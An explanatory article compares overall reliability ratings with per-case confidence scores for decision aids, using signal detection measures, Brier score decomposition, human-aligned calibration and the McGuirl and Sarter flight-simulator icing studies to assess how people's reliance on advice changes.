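# Showing Confidence for Each Automated Recommendation or One Overall Rating for the System

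## Overall ratings, case-by-case confidence and how reliance is measured

A decision aid recommends an answer or an action, which a person may accept or reject. Some aids read medical images, some warn pilots or plant operators, and some answer questions in ordinary language. No aid is always right, so designers usually tell users something about how reliable it is, and they have two ways to do it. An overall rating is a single statement about the whole system, such as "correct in 75% of cases". Case confidence is given with each recommendation and varies between them, so it might be 90% for one case and 60% for the next.

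An overall rating and case-by-case confidence can both accurately describe the same system. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave students an aid that recommended which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Out of every 100 recommendations, 75 were correct. For one group of students, the aid also labelled 50 of the 100 "highly confident", which the students learned meant 90%, and 45 of those were correct. It labelled the other 50 "somewhat confident", meaning 60%, and 30 of those were correct. A manual could therefore accurately describe the aid as "correct in 75% of cases", and a display could accurately show 90% for one mission and 60% for the next. McGuirl and Sarter studied which kind of information leads pilots facing ice in flight to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, and later researchers have studied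 versions of the same question with students, crowd workers and users of language models.

Overall ratings appear in manuals, validation reports and accuracy declarations. The European Union's AI Act will make them compulsory for high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions of use. According to its *Article 13* page, the instructions must also cover any known circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. Neither article requires a confidence figure with each output.

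Case confidence is common in classifiers, which often compute a probability for every possible answer anyway. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is also case confidence. Graded alarms offer a cruder form, with a level such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high". The form of advice varies in research too. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, in which the advice was a bare choice, a choice with a confidence level, or a set of class probabilities.

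A system's overall reliability affects how often people accept its advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment in which participants accepted 93% of the correct advice from a high-reliability aid and 88% from a low-reliability one. Participants knew the aid's reliability beforehand but also had experience working with it, so the stated rating may not account for the whole difference. An overall rating is the same for every case, so it cannot distinguish a bad recommendation from a good one. Confidence scores for each case can do so if they are well calibrated (80% of the cases marked 80% are correct) and have good resolution (high and low scores correspond to clearly different accuracy).

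### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Reliance means acting on the system's advice, while trust is an attitude. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) adopts Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust and reliance often occur together, but not always. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, or may trust it highly because it tends to agree with them. The risk of the decision and the user's own skill at the task also influence reliance, regardless of how much the user trusts the system.

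Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's reliability. Designers want it because they expect it to produce appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Users can fail to do this through over-acceptance, which is accepting wrong advice (also called misuse, over-reliance or a commission error), or under-acceptance, which is rejecting correct advice (also called disuse or under-reliance).

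The term "automation bias" is used less consistently. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, use it for the general tendency to over-rely on automation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes a narrower definition, in which people use the computer's output as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant searching, following its advice instead of checking other information. Under this definition, the bias can also produce errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. The narrower definition is more useful because it separates a cause (people stopped checking) from a result (people accepted wrong advice).

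An experiment on mammograms shows why that separation matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This is a large amount of over-acceptance, although the system was simulated and the experimenters chose its error rate. The percentages alone don't show how much of it was automation bias, because a radiologist who studied the image and let the suggestion settle a doubtful case would give the same wrong rating as one who barely looked.

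### Hit rate, correct rejection rate, d′ and c

Advice is correct or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it, which makes four outcomes. Suppose a user, Ana, works through 100 recommendations from the aid that is right 75 times in 100:

| | Ana accepts | Ana rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct (75) | Hit: 60 | Under-acceptance: 15 |
| Advice wrong (25) | Over-acceptance: 10 | Correct rejection: 15 |

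Her hit rate is the share of correct advice that she accepts, 60/75 = 0.80. Her correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that she rejects, 15/25 = 0.60. Either rate is misleading on its own, since a user can get a perfect hit rate by accepting everything or a perfect correct rejection rate by rejecting everything.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with how people tell signals from noise, offers a way to combine them. Suppose every recommendation gives the user an impression of how sound it looks, and the user accepts whenever the impression passes some threshold. Impressions scatter along a normal curve, with the same spread for correct and wrong advice, but correct advice looks sounder on average. Call the distance between the two averages d′, in standard deviations, and call the threshold c, counted from the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate,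 F for the share of wrong advice accepted (one minus the correct rejection rate), and Z for the function that turns a proportion into its position on the normal curve, the model gives

Z(H) = d′/2 − c

Z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting one equation from the other isolates d′, and adding them isolates c:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a user tells correct advice from wrong advice. Response bias (c) measures how readily the user agrees in general, and negative values mean the user leans toward agreeing. For Ana, Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.40) is −0.25, so her d′ is 1.09 and her c is −0.29. Each task in the example has two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer.

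| User | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c | Right answers of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 of 75 (0.80) | 15 of 25 (0.60) | 1.09 | −0.29 | 75 |
| Ben | 45 of 75 (0.60) | 20 of 25 (0.80) | 1.09 | +0.29 | 65 |
| Clara | 60 of 75 (0.80) | 20 of 25 (0.80) | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80 |

Ben is harder to persuade than Ana, but his d′ is the same as hers. He rejects 80% of the wrong advice and she rejects only 60%, so he would seem the more careful user in an evaluation that looked at wrong advice alone. He catches five more errors than Ana but also rejects fifteen more correct recommendations. A new display that made Ana respond like Ben would make her more sceptical but no better at telling wrong advice from correct advice. Clara shows the improvement designers hope for, with as many hits as Ana and as many correct rejections as Ben.

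Response bias can help a user make fewer errors. When three quarters of the advice is correct, a user with Ana's d′ makes the fewest errors at a c of about −1.0, which is a strong bias toward agreeing. Ana would then accept 94% of the correct advice, reject only 32% of the wrong advice, and get about 79 answers right instead of 75. This assumes both kinds of error are equally harmful. If accepting wrong advice is worse than rejecting correct advice, she should be less inclined to agree. An accurate overall rating can help users decide how strongly to favor agreeing.

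A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite Z, so Tatasciore and colleagues replaced 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials of that type. This correction gives someone who accepts all 100 recommendations a d′ of 0.42, even though that person has not distinguished correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Small differences in d′ between users who accept nearly every recommendation therefore mean little.

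### What the other measures miss

In April 2026 Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance that used behavioural data, and found little agreement on how to measure it. Sixteen studies reported final accuracy, eight reported how often users agreed with the aid, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer.

Agreement is the share of final decisions that match the advice, whether or not the advice was good. Ana agrees with 70 of 100 recommendations, but someone who accepted 70 at random would have the same agreement rate and a d′ of zero. Agreement also counts cases in which the user would have given the same answer without help. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the user's first answer already matched the advice.

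To measure switching, the experimenter asks for an answer, shows the advice, asks again, and counts how often users who first disagreed with the aid changed to its answer. The switching rate doesn't account for whether the advice was correct, so many recent studies split it into two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which users switched, among those where they were initially wrong and the advice was correct. Relative self-reliance is the share in which users kept their answer, among those where they were initially right and the advice was wrong.

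The split is useful in the dermatology study by Küper and colleagues, where 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice. The dermatologists had 1,384 chances to correct a wrong first answer and took 139 of them (10%). In another 569 cases, the advice was wrong and their first answer was right. They kept that answer 487 times (86%) and abandoned it 82 times. The net gain was 57 correct answers out of some 5,350, or about one percentage point. Most of the available benefit was lost because the dermatologists accepted too little of the correct advice. Final accuracy alone could not have distinguished this from advice of little value.

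Berger and colleagues found the same tendency across their ten datasets. When the aid's answer differed from theirs and was correct, people adopted it in 34% of cases, and when it differed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. Treating 0.34 as a hit rate and 0.20 as the share of wrong advice accepted gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6. This estimate is crude because it pools very different tasks, but it suggests weak discrimination and a strong attachment to first answers. The procedure could account for some of that attachment, since people may defend an answer they have just committed to.

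Studies that use the same term may also divide by different totals. One formula in the review by Raees and Papangelis divides the correct answers that users abandoned by all initial disagreements, which puts the dermatologists' over-reliance at 4%. Dividing by only the cases in which wrong advice could have misled them gives 14%. The traditional approach, which ten of the 22 studies follow, also counts cases where the user and the aid make the same mistake from the start as over-reliance, while the approach built on the two relative measures leaves them out. If the aid shows its advice at once, as in four of the studies, there is no first answer to compare with. Hit rate and correct rejection rate can still be calculated in that case, which is a good reason to prefer them when comparing displays.

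Final accuracy doesn't show whether people checked the recommendations. In the example above, Ana gets 75 answers right with her checking, and a user who accepts everything unread also gets 75 right. Equal accuracy can also conceal different kinds of error. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their c was 0.19 lower than that of unaided participants, and 0.34 lower when the recommendations came with explanations and uncertainty cues. Because a "hit" in this study means detecting a theme, the shift is in readiness to say "present", not in readiness to agree with the AI. The explanations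 and cues were also shown together, so we can't tell whether the cues caused the larger shift.

Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect but the least closely tied to behaviour. Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, had participants rate six statements from 1 to 5 after each block of 100 missions. Such ratings reflect how people feel about the aid as a whole. Case-by-case confidence is meant to help users trust the aid on the right cases, but these ratings can't be used to tell users who do so from those who trust it on every case.

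## What a confidence score for each case can add

The 90% and 60% labels in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment contain more information than the overall figure of 75%, but they help users only if they change what users do. Someone who would follow the advice as readily at 60% as at 90% will end up with the same answers whether they see the labels or the overall figure. Simple arithmetic gives the largest gain a user could get from the scores, a useful upper limit when reading the experiments.

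### Score calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A score is poorly calibrated if it doesn't match observed accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time. That model is overconfident, as neural networks commonly are. Calibration is a property of groups of cases. A single recommendation turns out either right or wrong, so it can't show whether its score was correct.

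A score can also be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution, meaning it doesn't separate high-accuracy cases from low-accuracy ones. An accurate overall rating is this kind of score, since it amounts to printing the same figure, such as "75%", beside every recommendation.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures both properties at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the recommendation was correct and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. With "75%" on every case, each of the 75 correct recommendations contributes 0.0625 and each of the 25 wrong ones contributes 0.5625, for an average of 0.1875. With 90% on half the cases and 60% on the other half, the average falls to 0.165. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, notes that forecasters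 can't improve their expected score by stating anything other than their honest best estimate.

The score splits into three parts. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives the version for the question that matters here, whether the system's chosen answer is correct:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Calibration error = average of (stated confidence − observed accuracy)²

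Resolution = average of (observed accuracy − overall accuracy)²

Base uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

"Observed accuracy" means the accuracy within each group of cases that share a score. Larger groups count for more in the averages. Base uncertainty depends only on how often the aid is right, so the choice of display doesn't affect it.

| What users see | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
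|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every case | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 90% and 60% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.1650 |
| The same two groups, marked 100% and 80% | 0.0250 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.1900 |

The overconfident labels in the bottom row do slightly worse than the overall rating, although they separate the same two groups of cases as the calibrated labels. Siegert's test for a useful forecast is that its resolution should exceed its calibration error, and here the resolution is slightly smaller. But a user who has learned from experience that "80%" means 60% would still get the full benefit of the separation.

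Developers can often repair calibration by relabelling the scores. Nizri and colleagues did this for a rain model using isotonic regression, which moves scores toward observed accuracy without reversing their order. The average gap between stated and observed accuracy fell from 0.089 to 0.008, and the Brier score fell from 0.153 to 0.142. The share of correct forecasts barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.7%. Poor resolution is harder to fix, because relabelling can't separate correct recommendations from wrong ones if the original scores didn't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI. On questions about detecting deception, a correct answer was about as likely to score lower than a wrong one as it was to score higher. Calibrated scores on those questions would add little to an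 overall rating.

### When scores lead to more right answers

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. Consider a user who can either follow the aid or rely on their own judgement, and who knows how accurate each is. With only an overall rating, the user has to pick one of them for every case, and should pick whichever has the higher average accuracy. With scores, the user can pick again at each score:

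Best accuracy with an overall rating = the larger of (aid's average accuracy, user's average accuracy)

Best accuracy with scores = the average, over all cases, of the larger of (aid's accuracy at that score, user's accuracy at that score)

Scores can't lower the best achievable accuracy, because the user can ignore them. They raise it only if the aid is more accurate than the user at some scores and less accurate at others.

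Suppose Dana is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. If she sees only the aid's overall rating of 75%, she should always follow the aid, and she would get 75% of cases right. If she sees that the aid scores half the cases at 90% and half at 60%, she should follow it on the 90% cases and use her own judgment on the 60% cases. She would then get (90 + 70)/2 = 80% right, which is five more correct answers per hundred cases.

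Emil is also right 70% of the time on average, but he tends to do better on the same cases as the aid. He gets 85% right where the aid's confidence is 90%, and 55% right where it is 60%. The aid is more accurate than he is in both groups, so he should follow it on every case, and he gets 75% right with or without the scores. They would not improve his accuracy even if he understood them perfectly and trusted the aid exactly as much as it deserved on each case.

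| User and aid | Best with overall rating | Best with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dana (70% on everything), aid at 90% and 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Emil (85% on the easy half, 55% on the hard half), same aid | 75% | 75% |
| A user who can only accept or reverse the advice, aid at 89% and 25% | 57% | 82% |

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) describe the same condition in words in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. In theory, people should rely on the AI when its confidence is high and on themselves when it is low, but this improves results only if they know something that makes up for the AI's errors. Cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too, so Emil is probably the more realistic of the two.

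Xu and colleagues' results look like his. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of their test questions correctly, and a majority vote of people recruited online got 49.9%. A program that chose between the two answers by their calibrated confidence reached 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a program that always chose correctly between them would have reached only about 78%. Experts might have contributed more than these participants. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives a general proof that once the errors of a person and an AI are correlated strongly enough, no rule that combines their answers by confidence can beat the better of the two.

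In the bottom row of the table, the aid's low-confidence advice is wrong so often that it is useful to do the opposite. The two accuracies, 89% for high-confidence advice and 25% for low-confidence advice, come from McGuirl and Sarter's flight simulator. If both scores come up equally often, the aid is right in 57% of cases overall. When there are only two possible answers, reversing advice that is right 25% of the time gives the right answer 75% of the time. A user with no skill at the task can therefore get (89 + 75)/2 = 82% right by accepting the high-confidence advice and reversing the rest.

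A gain of 25 points is unusually large, and it depends on an odd aid, whose low-confidence advice was right only a quarter of the time. A classifier that recommends the more probable of two answers and reports that probability never shows less than 50%, because below that point it would recommend the other answer. A designer who knew how often the low-confidence advice was wrong could also program the aid to recommend the opposite. With more than two answers, reversing the advice mostly fails, since rejecting one diagnosis out of four still leaves three.

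### Combining the score with one's own view

Dana and Emil choose between the aid's answer and their own without considering how sure they feel about each case. Most people have a sense of this, and a confidence score for each case lets them weigh their own confidence against the aid's.

Suppose Fara is 70% sure that the answer is B, and the aid recommends A. If both answers are equally common in general, and Fara and the aid rely on independent evidence, she can convert each probability to odds for B and multiply them. Her 70% gives odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the aid's confidence in A is 60%, the odds for B are 4 to 6, or 0.67. The combined odds are 1.56, which is a 61% chance that B is right.

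| Aid's confidence in A | Combined odds for B | Chance that B is right | Fara should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.56 | 61% | B |
| 75% | 0.78 | 44% | A |
| 90% | 0.26 | 21% | A |

If Fara is 70% sure of her answer and an aid with an overall rating of 75% disagrees, she should accept the aid's answer every time. With a score for each case, she should keep her own answer when the aid shows 60%. If she were 80% sure, she should always overrule the aid based on its overall rating, but accept its answer when it shows 90%. If she were 55% or 95% sure, neither score would change what she should do. A good display can therefore lead one person to accept the aid's answers less often and another to accept them more often, so a change in how often people agree with the aid doesn't show whether the scores helped.

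The calculation depends on both assumptions. If A is the more common answer, Fara's confidence and the aid's both already reflect that, so multiplying their odds counts it twice. Dividing the product by the starting odds for B corrects this. Shared evidence is a harder problem. If Fara and the aid both rely on the same blurred image, her 70% is partly based on evidence the aid has already used. If the aid has used everything she knows and more, she should choose A even when the aid's confidence is 60%. Users rarely know how much their evidence overlaps with the aid's, so the odds rule is better as a standard for judging decisions than as an instruction to follow at work.

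### When a low score makes checking worthwhile

Often a user can also check, by ordering another test, opening the source document or asking a colleague. If a check always reveals the right answer, it is worth making when

chance that the current best answer is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, a check costs $20, and the user can't judge an answer without checking it. If the user sees only an overall rating of 75%, the expected loss on each unchecked case is $25, so the user should check every case, at $20 each. With scores for each case, the expected loss is $40 on the half of cases scored 60% and $10 on the half scored 90%. The user should then check only the 60% cases, which lowers the average cost per case to ($20 + $10)/2 = $15.

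If a check costs less than 10, the user should check every case under either display, and if it costs more than 40, the user should check none. The scores save effort or prevent errors only when the cost is between 10 and 40. An imperfect check is worth less, and the user should then compare its cost with how much it improves accuracy.

A low score also doesn't always mean that a case is doubtful. In a two-answer task, advice that is right 25% of the time leaves no more doubt than advice that is right 75% of the time, because the user can choose the opposite answer. When the user also has a view, the doubt depends on the probability that combines both opinions. Fara's best answer is 61% likely to be right when the aid disagrees with her and its score is 60%, but only 56% likely when its score is 75%. She has more reason to check the case with the higher score, because the two opinions are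 more evenly matched.

### Human-aligned calibration

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that, for some tasks, a user who always trusts advice more when its confidence score is higher cannot make the best decisions, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Calibration holds on average over all cases, so among the cases where a particular user has doubts, a higher score can go with worse advice.

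An invented example shows how this can happen. An aid reads scans, and a doctor sees the same scans but has also examined the patients. In 200 cases the aid recommends diagnosis A, again with scores of 90% and 60%, and only one other diagnosis is possible.

| | Aid shows 90% | Aid shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor leans toward A | A correct in 86 of 88 (98%) | A correct in 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Doctor doubts A | A correct in 4 of 12 (33%) | A correct in 27 of 50 (54%) |
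| All cases | A correct in 90 of 100 | A correct in 60 of 100 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated. When the score is 60%, the scan is unclear, and the doctor's doubts mostly come from the same unclear scan. When the score is 90%, the scan looks clear, so a doctor who still has doubts has usually noticed something in the patient. The best policy is to accept the aid's recommendation unless the doctor has doubts and the score is 90%, which gives 154 right answers out of 200. A doctor who always trusts a higher score at least as much as a lower one can't follow that policy and can get at most 150 right, the same as by accepting every recommendation, so the scores add nothing.

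Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if this never happens. Write h for the user's own confidence in an answer and b for the aid's. The score is perfectly aligned if

P(answer is right | h, b) ≤ P(answer is right | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Under this condition, no rule does better than the best one that has people trust the aid more as its score rises. If the score violates the condition only slightly, that rule is only slightly worse than the best possible one.

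The proposed remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, a doubtful doctor would see 33% instead of 90% and 54% instead of 60%, and the simple rule would work again. The doctor has to give an opinion before the system shows a score, and the developers need enough past cases at each level of confidence. The new score already reflects the doctor's opinion, so a doctor who multiplied it by their own odds would count that opinion twice.

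Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also looked for the pattern in existing data on 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans across four tasks. People did follow the simple rule, raising their confidence in an answer more when the aid gave it a higher score, whatever they had thought at first. In all four tasks, they told the two possible answers apart better with the aid than alone. They beat the aid's scores only in identifying cities from photographs, the task closest to alignment. This is weak evidence because the tasks differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez themselves urge caution about the conclusion.

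Two years later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people for a card game. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a calibrated AI estimate and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards each group saw. When participants first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often.

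Alignment probably doesn't account for all of that difference, because the groups also saw different evidence. According to the paper's calculations, the best rule for trusting the AI more when its score was higher would have been nearly as accurate in the worst-aligned group as in the others. In a cleaner comparison, another group saw the same sort of cards as the worst-aligned group, and only the AI's score was changed, through multicalibration. The largest alignment violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants' final choice was the likelier colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

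Alignment may matter more for learning. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that with an aligned score, the best rule is a cutoff that depends on the user's own confidence. In the card game, with four levels of user confidence and 13 possible AI scores, a user would need to learn four cutoffs instead of the right response to 52 combinations. The paper measures regret, the total loss from decisions that fall short of the best rule. For |H| levels of user confidence, |B| scores and T decisions, the worst-case regret without alignment grows at least as fast as √(|H| · |B| · T). With perfect alignment, a learner can keep it to about √(|H| · T · log T), however many scores the aid uses.

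Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. The algorithms that looked for cutoffs did better than one that treated every combination separately, except on the task of guessing people's incomes from census data, which was also the least aligned of the four in the 2023 analysis. All the learners were algorithms, so it is still unknown whether people would learn faster from an aligned score.

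## The flight-simulator comparison of the two displays

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared an overall rating directly with case confidence by having instructor pilots fly through simulated ice. Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft stall, meaning that air stops flowing smoothly over the surface and it loses lift. Pilots often get little warning. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they mainly detect ice by looking for it, although they can't always see the tail. Bragg's team, which included Sarter, was developing an aid that would detect how ice was affecting the aircraft's flight. It used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to estimate the severity of icing from measurements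 such as speed and control positions.

### The earlier study of status and command displays

Sarter and Schroeder had already tested how pilots would use such an aid. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 approaches in a simulator that moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tail and four had none. The location matters because the usual recovery from a wing stall can make a tail stall worse. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that recommended a response. Each display was right 70% of the time.

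Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. According to Bragg and colleagues, pilots with an aid stalled 18% of the time when its information was right and 89% when it was wrong. These figures don't separate the two displays. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar, according to Goddard's (2012) summary in the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*.

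If the aid was right 70% of the time, those rates imply stalls on about 39% of approaches with ice, so on average the pilots would have been safer without it. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time just to match flying without it. Bragg and colleagues still saw a use for commands when a pilot has to act at once, even at the risk of a wrong action. They thought a status display might be better when there was more time or when a wrong action would be very dangerous.

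The pilots' training hadn't protected them from wrong advice. Goddard also summarises an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which 21 airline pilots saw a false engine-fire message. All of them shut down the engine, although under the instructions the message alone was not enough evidence of a fire. Bragg and colleagues put trust calibration first among their plans for further research, to keep pilots from relying too much on the icing aid.

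### Thirty pilots and two displays

McGuirl and Sarter had two groups of 15 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. One group learned only the aid's overall reliability, and the other saw continually updated information about its confidence. Price (2012) reports in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* that the overall reliability was 70% and that the confidence display covered the current approach and the four before it. Tatasciore and colleagues describe the display as a graph that showed whether confidence was high, variable or low. Goddard adds that the experiment varied the workload, the location of the ice and whether the aid gave its information as a status or a command.

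According to the paper's abstract, pilots who saw the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. Price reports that the group with only the overall rating made about twice as many errors on the main task and over-accepted the aid's recommendations most when workload was high.

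The better estimates of accuracy are the least surprising of these results. One group had heard about the aid's reliability once, while the other had a display about it to consult on each approach. The behavioural results matter more, and Goddard's thesis gives exact figures for how often the pilots followed the advice:

| What pilots saw | Advice correct | Advice followed at first | Odds of following it | Odds of switching to another recovery |
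|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 70% | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| High confidence | 89% | 80% | 0.51 | 1.52 |
| Variable confidence | 50% | 38% | 0.08 | 4.49 |
| Low confidence | 25% | 31% | 0.05 | 2.54 |

The last two columns compare the odds in each row with those in the overall-rating group. When confidence was variable, for example, pilots had about 4.5 times the odds of switching to another recovery.

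A pilot with no other evidence does best by following a 70% accurate aid every time. Following it on a random 70% of approaches would give the right response only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), assuming two possible responses. The comparison of 88% with 70% in Goddard's summary is therefore a misleading basis for concluding that the overall-rating group followed the advice more often than its accuracy justified. For the same reason, the confidence group's rates of 80%, 38% and 31% don't show good decisions merely because they rise and fall with the aid's accuracy.

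### Better first responses or more corrections

The rates in the table allow a rough estimate of how often each group's first response was right. The 28 approaches could have been 18 with high confidence, 6 with variable and 4 with low. This split fits the accuracy figures and would make the aid right 20 times (71%). The estimate also assumes that there were only two possible responses and that, at each confidence level, pilots followed correct and wrong advice at the same rate.

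| Aid's confidence | Approaches | Advice correct | Right first responses with overall rating | Right first responses with case confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | 16 | 14.3 | 13.2 |
| Variable | 6 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Low | 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| All (rounded) | 28 | 20 | 18.6 | 18.6 |

On these assumptions, the pilots who saw the aid's confidence gained about one right response by doubting low-confidence advice and lost about one by doubting high-confidence advice. Their d′ would be 0.66, compared with zero for the other group, but they would agree with the aid so much less often that their first responses were no better overall. If they had followed all the high-confidence advice, they would have been right about 21 times.

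The result would be slightly better with a mix of 18 high-confidence approaches, 2 variable and 8 low. The aid would then be right 68% of the time, and the confidence group would get about one more right response in 28 approaches. Pilots could also have done better than either estimate if they used the feel of the aircraft to tell good advice from bad within each confidence level. The assumption of two responses is uncertain too, because Price points out that more than one combination of controls could make the aircraft safe.

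Still, the estimate suggests that much of the reduction in stalls came after the first response. The pilot of an iced aircraft can tell that a recovery isn't working because the shaking continues. According to Goddard's summary, pilots with only the overall rating were more likely to stick with their first response even when the outcome suggested that the advice was wrong. A pilot who had seen variable or low confidence had a reason to give up on the advice sooner. This benefit would not occur in an experiment where participants give one final answer to each case, such as whether to accept a diagnosis or send a particular vehicle.

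### When rejecting low-confidence advice pays off

Tatasciore and colleagues report that a common strategy among the pilots was to always disagree with low-confidence advice, even when it was right. The group followed low-confidence advice 31% of the time, so not all the pilots can have used this strategy. If half of them never followed the advice, the other half must have followed it about 62% of the time.

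Rejecting low-confidence advice was sensible in this simulator, because three quarters of that advice was wrong. It would do harm with the aid in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, where people would reject 30 correct answers for every 20 wrong ones. Tatasciore and colleagues treat the strategy as a problem because it leads people to accept advice too rarely.

McGuirl and Sarter's pilots therefore had unusually informative scores. With the first mix of approaches above, the scores' resolution would be 0.060, compared with 0.0225 for Tatasciore and colleagues' two labels. McGuirl and Sarter also controlled the accuracy of the advice as an experimental factor, so they determined how good the scores were. Price quotes their definition of system confidence as an "accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy", which a real aid might not be able to provide. The experiment shows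 how pilots respond when they have such a prediction.

### Sample size, the trend display and expert users

Fifteen pilots in each group is a small sample. Each pilot flew 28 approaches, for a total of 420 per group, but approaches flown by the same person are not independent, and a few unusually careful pilots could affect their group's stall rate. Pilots followed the advice 88% of the time with the overall rating, but only 38% and 31% of the time at the two lower confidence levels. That drop is probably too large to be an accident of who was in which group. It is less certain how much the stall rate fell.

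The experiment also had no group without an aid, as Goddard notes. In the earlier study, an aid that was right 70% of the time probably did more harm than good, so even a large improvement over the overall-rating group might only have brought pilots back to the level they would have reached without an aid. McGuirl and Sarter's result supports showing confidence for each recommendation if pilots will have the aid anyway, but it doesn't show that they should have it.

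The display also showed the aid's confidence on earlier approaches alongside its current score, so pilots could see whether confidence was steady or changing. A pilot who saw it fall might have become suspicious before it was low. The other group had neither the current score nor the history, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from each, or whether a single number beside each recommendation would have worked as well.

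A graph takes time to read, which could be a serious problem during an approach. McGuirl and Sarter tested for this by having pilots watch for an equipment failure that happened once per session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. According to Price, McGuirl and Sarter took the lack of a difference as a sign that the display didn't demand extra attention. Price objects that a test everyone fails can't show whether one display is more demanding than another. She is right, and how much extra attention the display demands remains unknown.

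Instructor pilots could also make good use of a warning that the aid might be wrong, because they knew other ways to recover and could feel whether the aircraft was responding. Users who know little about the task may have no better answer of their own when the score is low. Price doubts that results from pilots apply to consumers choosing between insurance plans, who face different risks and may use different strategies. She found no gain from confidence displays when she tested them on that kind of choice, and Tatasciore and colleagues found none in their test with students.
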